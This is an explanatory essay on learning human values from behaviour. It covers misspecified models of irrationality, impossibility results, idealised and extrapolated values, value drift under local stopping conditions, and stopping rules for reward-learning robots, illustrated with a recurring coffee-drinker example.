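Assuming the wrong planner could sharply lower a learner's score. When a person's only errors were random noise, a learner that assumed the person was perfect scored 8.5 percent, while one that assumed the right kind of noise scored 90.7 percent. The last row fits the impossibility theorem, since learning the planner with nothing to constrain it was almost worthless.

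The learned planners lost some accuracy, though, because a neural network only approximates planning. When the simulated person was perfect, a learner with an exact planner scored 98.1 percent, and the network with known rewards scored 86.9 percent. The exact planner also beat that network on all five simulated people who had a bias but no noise, even though it wrongly assumed they were optimal. That is partly because the test was forgiving. Shah and colleagues point out that a machine could do well just by finding the best square and staying there.

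All this took place in simulation, where the experimenters wrote the true rewards themselves. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* why they also simulated their subjects. To test a learner on real people, experimenters would need to know what those people wanted, and if they were wrong about the people's biases, they would be wrong about that too.

### Using shared judgements

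People frequently call each other irrational, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share normative assumptions. Their theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so people can't have reached these judgements from observation and a preference for simple explanations alone. If a designer could extract the shared assumptions, a machine could use them to learn the rest from data.

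The normative assumption would then be that something is a mistake if people generally judge it to be one. The judges, and whoever chose them, would determine what counts as a mistake. This is appealing because it doesn't leave the decision to one programmer's formula.

Evans and colleagues in effect ran a small trial of the idea, because they used human judgement as the standard for their learner. They divided 120 people into two groups and showed both groups someone who had previously gone to the vegetarian café. One group then saw this person stop at the doughnut shop on the way, and the other saw the person take a detour to avoid it. The first group rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation, and the second group rated avoiding temptation highest. But when 50 people saw the record of two doughnut visits and one café visit, only 54 percent concluded that the person preferred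 the café, which is compatible with an even split given the margin of error of 7 points.

People may agree that temptation exists but disagree about what a particular person wants. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures, and a machine would need some rule for combining them. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for later work.

### How a learner becomes certain of the wrong answer

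None of these assumptions will be exactly right, so the model of the person will be misspecified, meaning that it will differ from how people really behave. An exact model would need a full account of how preferences produce behaviour, and Skalse and Abate note that such an account would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology.

A learner with a misspecified model may neither stay uncertain nor detect that something is wrong. Suppose a morning without coffee is worth 2 points more to the woman than a morning with it, but a craving adds 4 points to the coffee at the moment of choice. She then chooses as if coffee were 2 points better, and at β = 1 she drinks it on 88 mornings in 100.

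The learner assumes noisy rationality, and its model doesn't include cravings. It considers two hypotheses, that coffee is 2 points better for her than no coffee (W) or 2 points worse (C). It expects her to have coffee on 88% of mornings under W and 12% under C. Each morning with coffee therefore multiplies the odds of W over C by about 7.4, and each morning without it divides them by 7.4. After ten mornings, nine of them with coffee, the odds of W have risen by a factor of almost nine million.

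This is a false finish, because the learner's beliefs have settled on a single wrong answer. Its predictions don't reveal the error, since W predicts 88 coffees in 100 and that is what happens. The learner would also pass a stopping test that relied on the same model of the woman.

She would have been better off if the machine had learned nothing. With a starting probability of 0.6 for W, the coffee machine from the first example serves coffee on request, which is worth −2 a year to her if C is true. Once it is sure of W, it permanently guarantees the coffee, which is worth −10.

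If the designers had given the craving an even chance of being real, the learner would have settled at 0.6 for W, because W without a craving and C with one predict exactly the same mornings. The learner became nearly certain only because the designers left the craving out.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe the general case. Let g be the way the person's behaviour really arises from a reward function, f the way the learner assumes it does, and R* the true reward function. The learner settles on some reward function R_h for which

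f(R_h) = g(R*)

The two sides match, so the fit is perfect. But if f and g differ, R_h can be far from R*.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect with many kinds of bias. They generated 20 small random worlds, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 candidate reward functions, and simulated people who were short-sighted, overoptimistic, averse to losses or convinced that they controlled chance events. They then compared a learner that knew the person's bias with one that assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the biases themselves, and sometimes the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

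When the learner knew the bias, it could often learn more from irrational people than from rational ones. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned 7 steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the learner could infer almost nothing from their behaviour. Drivers who planned only 3 steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Their behaviour provided about half of the information needed to identify the right reward function.

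In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This may be because, as in the craving example, a learner that allows for a craving of roughly the right size can at least consider the correct answer.

Good predictions are a poor guide to whether a learner has the right reward function. Steinhardt and Evans, in a 2017 post on misspecified models, stress that machine learning is good at matching what we can observe but worse at inferring hidden quantities such as preferences. In the maze experiments, Shah and colleagues also tested how well each learner predicted the person's moves after the walls had changed. For the perfect planner, the learner that started with no assumption about the planner predicted best, with 72.4 percent of moves right, yet its inferred rewards earned only 2.6 percent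 of the possible reward. The exact planner predicted 25.7 percent of moves and earned 98.1 percent. Ties between equally good moves make these prediction scores hard to interpret, but the scores clearly don't track the quality of the inferred rewards.

### How much error each standard model can take

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, sets out exactly which departures the three standard models tolerate. It uses two tests. The easier test requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the harder test requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

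| The learner assumes | Departures that still give the right best policies | Departures that still give the right ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect planner | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any behaviour in which the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A different β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Behaviour that would also fit the model under some reward function with the same best policies | A different weight on variety |

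Boltzmann rationality does surprisingly well on the easier test. If the woman picks her best option on nine mornings in ten and otherwise chooses at random, a learner that assumes Boltzmann noise will misjudge the size of her preferences but not their direction. The assumption can be somewhat wrong because it lets the learner infer more from her behaviour than it needs to find the best policy. A perfect planner's behaviour shows only which actions are best, so any mistake will mislead a learner that assumes perfection.

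The slack covers mistakes only if they are rarer than good choices, so it does not cover the craving, which makes the woman take the worse option most of the time.

If the learner's discount rate differs from the person's, none of the standard models passes either test, except in worlds where actions have no effect on what happens next. The same is true of every model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged.

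The woman's walk to work shows how this goes wrong. Her discount rate is 0.9, leaving the café with a coffee is worth 3 to her, queuing is worth −1, and staying in the café an extra step is worth 0. Suppose the learner knows the values of leaving with a coffee (3) and taking the direct route (0), but believes that her discount rate is 0.5. Her choices at home show that setting out for the café is 1.7 points better than the direct route. To find the value of queuing, x, the learner solves x + 0.5 × 3 = 1.7. It gets x = 0.2 and concludes that she likes the queue. Her choices in the café show that staying one more step is worth 2.7 in total. To find the value of the extra step itself, z, the learner solves z + 0.5 × 3 = 2.7 and gets 1.2.

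If a machine then plans for her with these rewards and her real discount rate, it calculates that staying forever is worth 1.2/(1 − 0.9) = 12 and leaving is worth 3, so it never lets her go to work. A machine that also planned with 0.5 would avoid this, because the two errors cancel in the town where it learned, but they don't cancel everywhere. If the café opened only one morning in four, setting out would really be worth −0.325, but this machine would calculate 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.575 and send her there anyway.

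All three models also fail when the learner has wrong beliefs about the environment. If the café opens on half of mornings and the learner thinks it always opens, her 59 visits in 100 look like strong dislike of the queue. The learner puts the value of setting out at 0.35 − 2.7 = −2.35, but the true figure is −1. Skalse and Abate also cite work by Freedman and colleagues on learners that are wrong about which options a person had, an error that can be catastrophic. A learner that doesn't know the café has run out of tea, for example, may take an order for coffee as a preference for coffee.

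Restricting which reward functions the learner may consider hardly changes these results. But both tests are all-or-nothing, and a learner could fail them by a tiny amount, so the 2024 paper replaces them with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate conclude that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors on this scale.

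That could happen when choices are nearly even. Suppose a woman values coffee 2 points above tea but chooses almost at random, with β = 0.01. She picks coffee on 50.5% of mornings. If some small influence outside the model lowers that by one percentage point, to 49.5%, the learner infers that she prefers tea by 2 points.

### People who are still learning what they want

All these models treat the person's way of choosing as fixed, but it can change as the person learns. Someone who has just moved to a new town, for example, doesn't yet know which café they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine that watches such a person. The person tries things and finds out how good they are, but the machine sees only what the person does.

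The weakest assumption they consider is that the person's regret vanishes, meaning that the person's average loss per step shrinks towards zero. For example, if the total loss after T mornings is at most √T, then the average is at most 0.1 after 100 mornings and 0.01 after 10,000. The machine can then learn to choose well by doing whatever the person did the last time they were in the same situation. If there is only one situation, the machine's total regret is at most 1 more than the person's, since it makes the same choices one step later.

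Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the machine can recover little beyond the best action from this assumption. For any method of estimating the rewards, there is some person with vanishing regret for whom the method's errors never shrink to zero. Once the newcomer has settled on one café, they may never visit the others again, so the machine can't tell whether those are slightly worse or awful. It knows enough to choose a café in the same town, but not to pick a replacement if the favourite closes.

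The machine can learn more if we also assume that the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula using their current estimates, and that those estimates approach the truth fast enough. It can then work out how much worse the worse cafés are by counting how often the person visits them, as with any Boltzmann-rational person. If the first 20 visits rest on bad estimates, they make up a fifth of the data after 100 visits but only a fiftieth after 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove bounds on the error of this method, with less weight on situations the person has rarely been in. The bounds require a known β, and they also require a fixed total for the rewards because the counts reveal only differences. It is still a conjecture that a machine can also match the person's eventual pattern of choices at a good rate.

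Both are normative assumptions that the analysts make. They imply that whatever a person ends up doing is what they wanted to do. A woman who has given in to the same craving every morning for twenty years is not reducing her regret, so a machine that assumes vanishing regret has already ruled out C.

### Unlimited data and computing power

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that more data and computing power would not remove the difficulty. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, he assumes that the learner already has the person's whole policy, and he also assumes a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The learner then has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem and considers it wide open.

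If the machine only has to match a human expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better, and a perfect one gives perfect imitation. To do better than the expert, the machine has to discard some of the expert's behaviour, and only a model of the expert's mistakes can identify which parts. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

Engineers usually improve a model by rewarding accurate predictions, but that doesn't help to build a model of human error. The policy already predicts everything a person does, and accuracy doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part. Asking what the brain was built to optimise doesn't help either, since the most likely answer is something like reproductive success. Christiano thinks progress in cognitive science could produce an answer but is more likely to show that the question was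 not well defined.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. The approach may work for inferring what someone wants from a drive across town, but it probably won't work for designing a city or running a company, because the consequences spread far beyond anything the error model covers.

Stuart Russell is more hopeful. By Christiano's account of a discussion between them, Russell accepts that the problem may be hard in the limit, but thinks cognitive science may be able to keep up with AI, so that researchers at each stage would have a model of human error good enough for the machines of the time. Christiano finds this plausible mainly as a stopgap, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science.

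The results of Chan and colleagues give Russell's hope some support, since an approximate model of the right bias often worked well. But researchers would need to know whether their model was still good enough, and they couldn't find out by checking its predictions, because even the learner whose model left out cravings predicted the woman's mornings perfectly.

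## Whether there is a settled set of values to arrive at

The learner that left out cravings was wrong about the coffee drinker because she had a true reward function that differed from the one it inferred. Experimenters write that function in a simulation, but with a real person, researchers assume that one exists. If none exists, or if it is only partly formed, better evidence would not remove some of a value learner's uncertainty, because there would be no fact to learn.

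### Whether preferences are facts about a person

Armstrong thinks there is no such function to find. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicting that it will act to get what it wants. Physics works better for predicting the path of a planet, but the intentional stance works better for predicting how a game of Go against the program AlphaZero will end, because we can assume that the program is trying to win.

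Dennett's stance is a tool for prediction. Armstrong also describes a preference stance, in which we divide a person's behaviour into preferences and lapses of rationality so that we can give them what they prefer. The impossibility theorem showed that we can't tell from good predictions whether we divided the behaviour correctly. Armstrong thinks this is because the division is an interpretation, which we choose for a purpose.

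Inferring what someone wants from their behavior rarely feels like making an assumption, because people evolved to read each other this way. Armstrong adds that our goals evolved together with our expectations of how people with such goals behave, so guessing what someone wants also helps us guess what they will do next.

Veedrac, who had compared preferences to temperature, was not persuaded. Veedrac prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and thinks anyone who denied this would be factually wrong. Armstrong said that a generic outside observer would not attribute any specific set of preferences to us. Veedrac replied that an observer who also understood what experiences feel like would surely notice that people like some things more than others.

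Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, suggests what such an observer might find. On this account, values are concepts in the brain that group situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that carry a good or bad feeling. A model of those concepts could be more or less accurate, and it could correct mistaken inferences from people's choices. In one psychological test, children get the treats from whichever tray they *don't* point to. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and so receive two, even though they understand the rule. From their choices alone, they would seem to prefer fewer treats.

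But Sotala also cites evidence that wanting and liking are separate processes in the brain, and that either can change without the other. The definition favours liking because enjoyment seems closer than compulsion to what matters to people. Sotala offers this as an intuition and a preliminary conjecture. If the coffee drinker craves coffee but doesn't enjoy it, somebody would still have to decide that enjoyment is what counts, just as with the brain scan.

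Veedrac seems right about agony, and Armstrong about many less extreme cases. People dislike agony, want to avoid it and still reject it after thinking it over, so any reasonable interpretation of their preferences includes avoiding it. When what people want, what they like and what they judge best on reflection differ, there are facts about each but no further fact about which one is their preference.

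### Preferences formed when somebody asks

Some of those facts may not exist until somebody asks for them. Armstrong and Mindermann used an experiment with social security numbers to show how complicated human biases are, and it is also relevant here. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students said whether they would buy each product for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars, then named the most they would pay for it. They knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase.

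Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the lower-rated one.

Ariely and his co-authors think that people start with a range of acceptable prices rather than a single value. Suppose a student would accept anything from $5 to $30 for an average wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. Asked whether they would pay $25 for the average wine, the student could say yes or no, and happens to say yes. The student remembers this answer and keeps later ones consistent with it, so the rare wine must now be worth more than $25 to them. A value learner watching the later choices would see orderly behaviour and could fit a reward function to it very well, but the level of that function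 would depend on the $25 in the first question, which has nothing to do with wine.

The students might have known too little about the products. To test this, Ariely and colleagues played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second noise, so that they knew what they were pricing. The experimenters then asked some people whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. When everyone later named the payment they required for sounds of various lengths, the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60. A third group, which had heard no price, asked for 44.

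Nothing in the experiment shows that the third group's figure of 44 cents is the true value and the other two are biased. The third group also had to come up with its number somehow.

Later research suggests that the effect is usually smaller than this. In *Anchoring in economics*, Maniadis reports a meta-analysis of 53 price studies that found a moderate effect, weaker than early studies had reported. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found that the effect stays large after allowing for unpublished results but shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number. Social security digits are close to random, so the keyboard prices probably overstate how easily an irrelevant number can move a valuation. The two analyses disagree about whether paying people for good answers helps.

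If people invent only the amounts and their rankings are stable, a learner can still serve someone who is choosing between a keyboard and a trackball. It would have more trouble with gambles, which depend on how much better one thing is than another. In three other studies, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. If the coffee drinker is like this, neither W nor C is true of her yet, and how a machine first asks about coffee might determine which one becomes true.

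### What people would want if they knew more

An obvious remedy is to ignore what people say on the spot and work out what they would say after careful thought. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this second want Fred's *volition*.

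Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should start from the volition of humanity as a whole, which he describes as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up together for longer.

Correcting Fred's belief about the boxes requires only a fact. But suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. He says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Most people would agree, but leaving it out favors some of Fred's desires over others, and a fact about the world is no longer enough to justify that.

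Yudkowsky expects that extrapolating volition will sometimes fail to give a settled answer. He uses *spread* for when a person's volition could come out in several ways, and *muddle* for when it contradicts itself, for example if someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Where humanity's future depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, he wants the machine to leave the options open and wait.

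Yudkowsky also presents the scheme as a starting procedure, used to work out which procedure people would want in its place. Different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He accepts this as long as the result is a good place to live. He thinks it unlikely that there is a grand theory of what is right for us to discover, and expects that people will have to find the answer "by making the decision". So even the best-known proposal for extrapolating values does not guarantee that a single answer already exists.

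### A process defined by where it stops

Armstrong agrees that people's current values are too unsettled to be a target, and that we need some way to extrapolate them. In *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, he objects that such processes typically end when nobody wants any further change.

Several unpleasant futures satisfy that condition. People might pursue pleasure until they reach a stupor they don't want to leave. Human minds running on computers might compete by cutting away everything inefficient in themselves, until nobody is left to object. In another of Armstrong's examples, a fairly altruistic being improves itself through a series of rational steps and ends up destroying all life. He concludes that the end point of these processes depends more on the stopping condition than on the starting values.

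Armstrong illustrates the drift with a game. Two players each hold a number and take turns changing it until neither wants to change any more. As he words the rules, the player with the higher number is paid that number, so a player can earn more by going back up, and the numbers need not fall to the minimum. The game works as he intends if both players are paid the *lower* of the two numbers and the player with the lower number gets 2 euros extra. Suppose both players start at 100 and think only about their next payment.

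| Turn | First player's number | Second player's number | First is paid | Second is paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 99 | 100 | 101 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 100 |
| 3 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 97 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

On every turn, the player who moves gains exactly 1 euro by choosing the number just below the other player's, more than any other number would give. The game ends after 100 turns, because the player at 1 can't go below the other player's 0 and would gain nothing by matching it. The players finish with 2 euros between them, when they could have had 200.

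The stopping condition is *local*, meaning that it depends only on whether either player wants to move now. The players meet it at 1 and 0, but didn't meet it at 100 each. Since the condition doesn't depend on where they started, it puts no limit on how far they can fall. If they had started at a million each, they would still have finished at 1 and 0, losing almost two million euros between them.

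The game shows that a local condition doesn't prevent drift, but it doesn't show that extrapolated values would drift. The slide happens only because the two players' interests conflict, and one player alone would have no reason to go down. A person with conflicting desires might be similar, but that is an extra assumption. In another respect, the game understates the problem. Its players still care about euros at the end and can see what they have lost, while people whose values have drifted would judge the result by their new values and might be delighted with it.

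Armstrong's main remedy is to penalize the process for moving too far from its starting point. In the game, a fine of 2 euros for every euro below 100 would stop the slide, because dropping to 99 would gain 1 euro and cost 2. He also suggests preventing any agent from steering the process, though this would only make the drift random instead of deliberate. He doubts that rules such as "no coercion" would help, because anyone who could define coercion for a machine would already be close to solving the original problem.

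A penalty needs a measure of distance between values. One proposal in the discussion of Armstrong's post defines the distance from one set of values to another as how much is lost, judged by the first set, if a machine serves the second instead. In the first coffee table, a machine that serves W guarantees the coffee, which is worth 10 a year if W is true. A machine that serves C removes the coffee, which is worth −20 if W is true. The distance from W to C is therefore 30. If C is true, removing the coffee is worth 10 and guaranteeing it is worth −10, so the distance from C to W is only 20.

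The penalty would therefore depend on whether she starts at W or at C, which the learner couldn't determine. Armstrong admits that people's initial values are not properly defined. He still thinks we can tell that a world of paperclips is further from them than one in which recognisable human beings do recognisably human things. That seems right, but this comparison would only prevent extreme drift.

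### Whether far away means worse

One commenter replied that distant values aren't necessarily bad. The commenter values nature, literature and democracy, but wouldn't mind if their descendants replaced all three with something incomprehensible, as long as the descendants were happy and suffered little. Armstrong answered that someone like this values literature for their own life and not for everyone's, so a future without it isn't far from their values. The measure in the last example is consistent with this, since it counts only changes that the original values treat as losses. The two therefore disagree less than it seems, but the commenter's example shows that penalizing every kind of change would be too strict.

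Armstrong's argument also makes him suspicious of some forms of *moral realism*, the view that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. If people can discover these facts, whatever counts as discovering them becomes another local stopping condition. A second commenter objected that the bad examples are bad because we don't want them, not because they involve stopping. A future that switched back and forth between stupor and mindless efficiency would never settle, but it would be about as bad as either. By contrast, many people do want to reach the moral truth, wherever it is.

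Armstrong replied that people today ought to be able to recognise a good destination as at least tolerable, even if parts of it seem odd. Someone confident that the destination is good should also not object to a penalty for distance, since it would make little difference if they were right.

A moral realist, however, may expect the truth to shock us, as Armstrong acknowledges, and history gives some support to this. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans in 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled at interracial marriage. If the future had needed to seem acceptable to them, they might have prevented a change that most people now regard as progress. Yudkowsky thinks any good future is certain to contain something that would horrify us.

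But calling the change progress means judging it by the values people ended up with, and people in the stupor could defend their own history in the same way. So we can't use hindsight to decide how strong the tie to the present should be. A strong tie protects people from disasters that their future selves would approve of, but it also preserves whatever they are wrong about now. Yudkowsky considers a compromise in which a broad-minded person previews the outcome and answers only yes or no, but he leaves open whether people in the past should have a veto.

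### Different idealisations end in different places

Philosophers have a general version of Yudkowsky's idea, in which something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of that person would value it. Joe Carlsmith, whose best guess had been something like this view, examines its problems in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He contrasts people with a robot that has "maximise paperclips" written in a slot in its program. We could make the robot cleverer and check that the slot still contained the same words. People have no such slot, and idealisation is supposed to produce what would go in it. So we can't require idealisation to preserve a person's values, because there are no settled values to compare until it ends.

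Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her too. She now thinks of it as brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had shown her a better way to live. Giving her all the facts doesn't settle which view is right, because she can already predict what the book would do to her.

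The order of events might matter as well. Suppose the coffee drinker spends one month with a professional coffee taster and another learning to observe her cravings, and the first month affects how she responds to the second. In one order she ends up wanting coffee (W), and in the other she ends up wanting to be free of it (C), though she has had the same experiences and learned the same facts in both cases. A machine designed to learn what she would want if she were fully informed then has two correct answers.

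She could choose the procedure herself, but she might be as divided about procedures as she is about coffee. Letting her idealised self choose doesn't help, because almost any procedure can produce someone who approves of it. A person brainwashed into maximising paperclips could regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. Carlsmith therefore objects that self-ratification is too easy to obtain, which is another form of Armstrong's complaint about local stopping conditions. Adding more checks leads to a regress. If ten copies of a person think about each step for a thousand years, we can still ask why we didn't use a hundred copies and a billion years.

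Carlsmith considers two responses to this. The procedures might all converge, which he says would be convenient. Or we could tolerate some disagreement, because nearly all of a person's plausible idealised selves would agree on a lot. Hardly any of his own, for example, would want to spend their lives eating bricks. The coffee drinker will prefer a clean cup to a dirty one whichever order her two months come in, so a machine can safely give her a clean one.

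In the comments on the essay, Christiano suggests taking small steps, with the people at each stage approving the next. We might first imagine versions of ourselves who face no risk of extinction or destructive conflict, and trust them to decide how to continue. He considers this a useful rule of thumb that loses its value once we have fixed the most obvious problems. The players in Armstrong's game also got to the bottom through a chain of small steps, approving each one along the way. Christiano sees a related risk that early steps can change the balance of power between groups, or between one person's conflicting desires.

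Carlsmith concludes that people have to create some of their values by choosing them. A friend of his was distressed to think that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, even if every idealisation procedure led to it. In his view, what we would want under ideal conditions is one more fact about us, and we still have to decide what to do about it.

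Another commenter, Wei Dai, thinks this gives up too soon, because the idealising view could be a placeholder until we understand what morality is, and our failure to answer a question is only weak evidence that it has no answer. This caution is reasonable, since nobody has ever been idealised and we don't know how much the results would differ. Carlsmith calls that an empirical question and guesses that the results would be fairly sensitive to where people start.

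### What finishing would then mean

Sotala's example from American law shows how a value can be too unformed to discover and still limit what people can reasonably decide. Traditionally, a landowner owned the air above the land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have made every flight across the country a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. A value learner that had studied landowners in 1850 could not have found the height at which their rights ended, because nobody had needed to decide it, though it might have learned why they cared about their land. Sotala suggests that the new rule seemed acceptable because it barely weakened landowners' position while making air travel possible.

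If Veedrac or the moral realists are right about some question, finishing means discovering the answer, and a learner can finish with the wrong one. If Carlsmith is right about it, the person finishes by deciding. A machine could help by explaining what each choice would lead to, but if it claimed to have discovered the answer, it would be making the decision for her. If inventions and experiences keep raising new questions, as the aeroplane did, people can settle particular questions but can't finish the whole process. One person's values probably include all three cases.

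The meaning of the coffee machine's 0.7 probability for W depends on whether there is a fact about what the woman wants. If there is, 0.7 measures the machine's ignorance, and the right kind of evidence could in principle move it towards 0 or 1. If she hasn't made up her mind, 0.7 can only be a forecast of what she will decide. The machine would calculate the same averages and permanently guarantee her coffee in either case, but in the second it would be acting on a decision she had not yet made.

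## Stopping rules, and what they do when values are not identified

A value learner has to act at some point, even if the person is still forming her preferences. A *stopping rule* is a test for when the learner should stop gathering evidence and rely on what it has. Researchers have published several, mostly for robots that watch demonstrations or ask their users questions. These rules generally assume that the person has a true reward function and that the robot has the right model of how she acts on it. Some work very well under those assumptions. The rules behave quite differently when the evidence can't identify what the person wants.

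### Waiting for the policy to settle, or for regret to fall

Trinh and colleagues test three rules on a robot that receives one demonstration at a time. After each demonstration, the robot updates its posterior, picks the most probable reward function and works out the best policy for it. Under the *unchanged-policy rule*, it stops once that policy has stayed the same for p demonstrations in a row. Under the *held-out test*, it sets aside some demonstrations, such as every fifth one, and stops once its policy chooses the same action as the person in all of them. Both rules are simple, but neither estimates how much reward the robot would lose through its remaining mistakes.

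The *regret rule*, which Trinh and colleagues propose, does estimate this. The robot stops when

P(regret ≤ ε | D) ≥ α

where D is the set of demonstrations, ε is the largest regret the person will accept, and α is how sure the robot has to be. Doubling every reward would double the regret, so Trinh and colleagues divide it by the regret of a policy that acts at random. A regret of 0 then means that the robot does as well as possible, and a regret of 1 means that it does no better than chance.

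To estimate the probability, the robot draws a sample of reward functions from its posterior, computes its regret under each and sorts the results. With 100 samples and α = 0.95, it checks whether the second-worst regret is at most ε. Checking the sixth-worst would be enough if the sample were representative, but the sample might by chance contain too few reward functions under which the regret is high.

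Trinh and colleagues tested the three rules on four simulated tasks, which were crossing a grid, driving in traffic, landing a spacecraft, and reaching a goal without falling into lava. A perfect score of 1 meant that the robot stopped when its true regret was at most ε, and only then. On the grid and in traffic, the regret rule scored close to 1 for every ε from 0.1 to 0.5 and needed at least 25 percent fewer demonstrations than the held-out test. The unchanged-policy rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the regret rule on these two tasks but was much less accurate. On the other two tasks, where positions vary continuously, the regret rule needed the fewest demonstrations of the three.

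It also needs far fewer demonstrations than older guarantees. A robot using a 2004 formula by Abbeel and Ng would need about 1.6 million demonstrations to be 95 percent sure that its regret was below 0.1 on a set of small grids. With the newer method, a robot's own estimate of its worst plausible regret on a 5-by-5 grid fell close to zero after five or six demonstrations.

Eleven people then taught the robot themselves, without knowing which rule it was using. Trinh and colleagues set α to 0.95 and ε to 0.3 for the regret rule, and p to 3 for the unchanged-policy rule. Afterwards, each person rated how well the robot's policy matched what they had intended.

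| | Regret rule | Unchanged policy | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: average rating out of 5 | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: average rating out of 5 | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. People made mistakes in 14 percent of their demonstrations on the grid and 8 percent in traffic, and the regret rule still worked despite these mistakes. In a separate simulation, the rule remained more than 95 percent accurate until about 30 percent of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

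These are good results for a robot whose teacher has a definite goal. In the grid task, the experimenters gave people a reward function to teach, and in the traffic task, people wrote down their own as a list of numbers. Nobody had a craving that conflicted with the list. The study therefore shows that the stopping rule can detect when a robot has learned a goal that somebody could have written down, which is easier than learning what a person wants from her life.

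### Stopping when questions cost too much

A robot that asks questions also has to consider the user's time. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, study a robot that shows someone two ways of moving and asks which is better. They measure the information in a question as

information = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty about the answer

Suppose the robot asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. It can't predict the answer, mainly because the person can hardly tell the two speeds apart and will answer almost at random. The robot would therefore learn almost nothing from asking. It would learn more from a question that the person finds easy but whose answer it can't predict.

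Each question Q also has a cost c(Q), such as the time it takes to answer. Writing I(Q) for the information, the robot stops when

max over Q of [I(Q) − c(Q)] < 0

which means that even the best available question costs more than it brings. This rule looks only one question ahead, so it might seem to miss a series of questions that would pay off together. Bıyık and colleagues prove that it doesn't. The answers partly repeat each other, so several questions together never bring more information than the sum of what each would bring alone. If the best single question makes a loss, so does any series. If the best question at least breaks even, asking it does no harm.

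In simulations with 100 random users, the rule stopped the robot at close to the best moment on every task. But Bıyık and colleagues had first chosen a sensible cost by checking when learning levelled off for another 100 simulated users, which they could see only because they knew those users' true reward functions. Their studies with real people tested whether the questions were easy, not when the robot should stop. They also acknowledge that the accuracy of their model of human answers limits the whole approach.

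The rule also measures questions by how many bits of information they yield, although some bits matter more than others. Learning whether a woman prefers a red cup or a blue one counts for as much as learning whether she wants coffee. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) instead values a question by how much the answer will improve later tasks. It studies programs that carry out tasks on websites for a particular user, and scores them after subtracting a penalty for asking questions. A program that asked nothing scored 6.29. One that asked everything averaged about 13.5 questions and scored 4.92, and one that asked about 3.7 questions, chosen for their impact, scored 6.68. Many of the useful answers outweighed the penalty only after the program had used them several times, so a rule based only on the current task would stop the questions too early.

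A robot's choice of questions also affects how soon it can stop. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot first watches demonstrations and then picks pairs of movements that differ in the features the demonstrations left ambiguous. But no choice of question helps if all the remaining candidate reward functions predict the same answer to every question.

### Looking for a plan that suits every candidate

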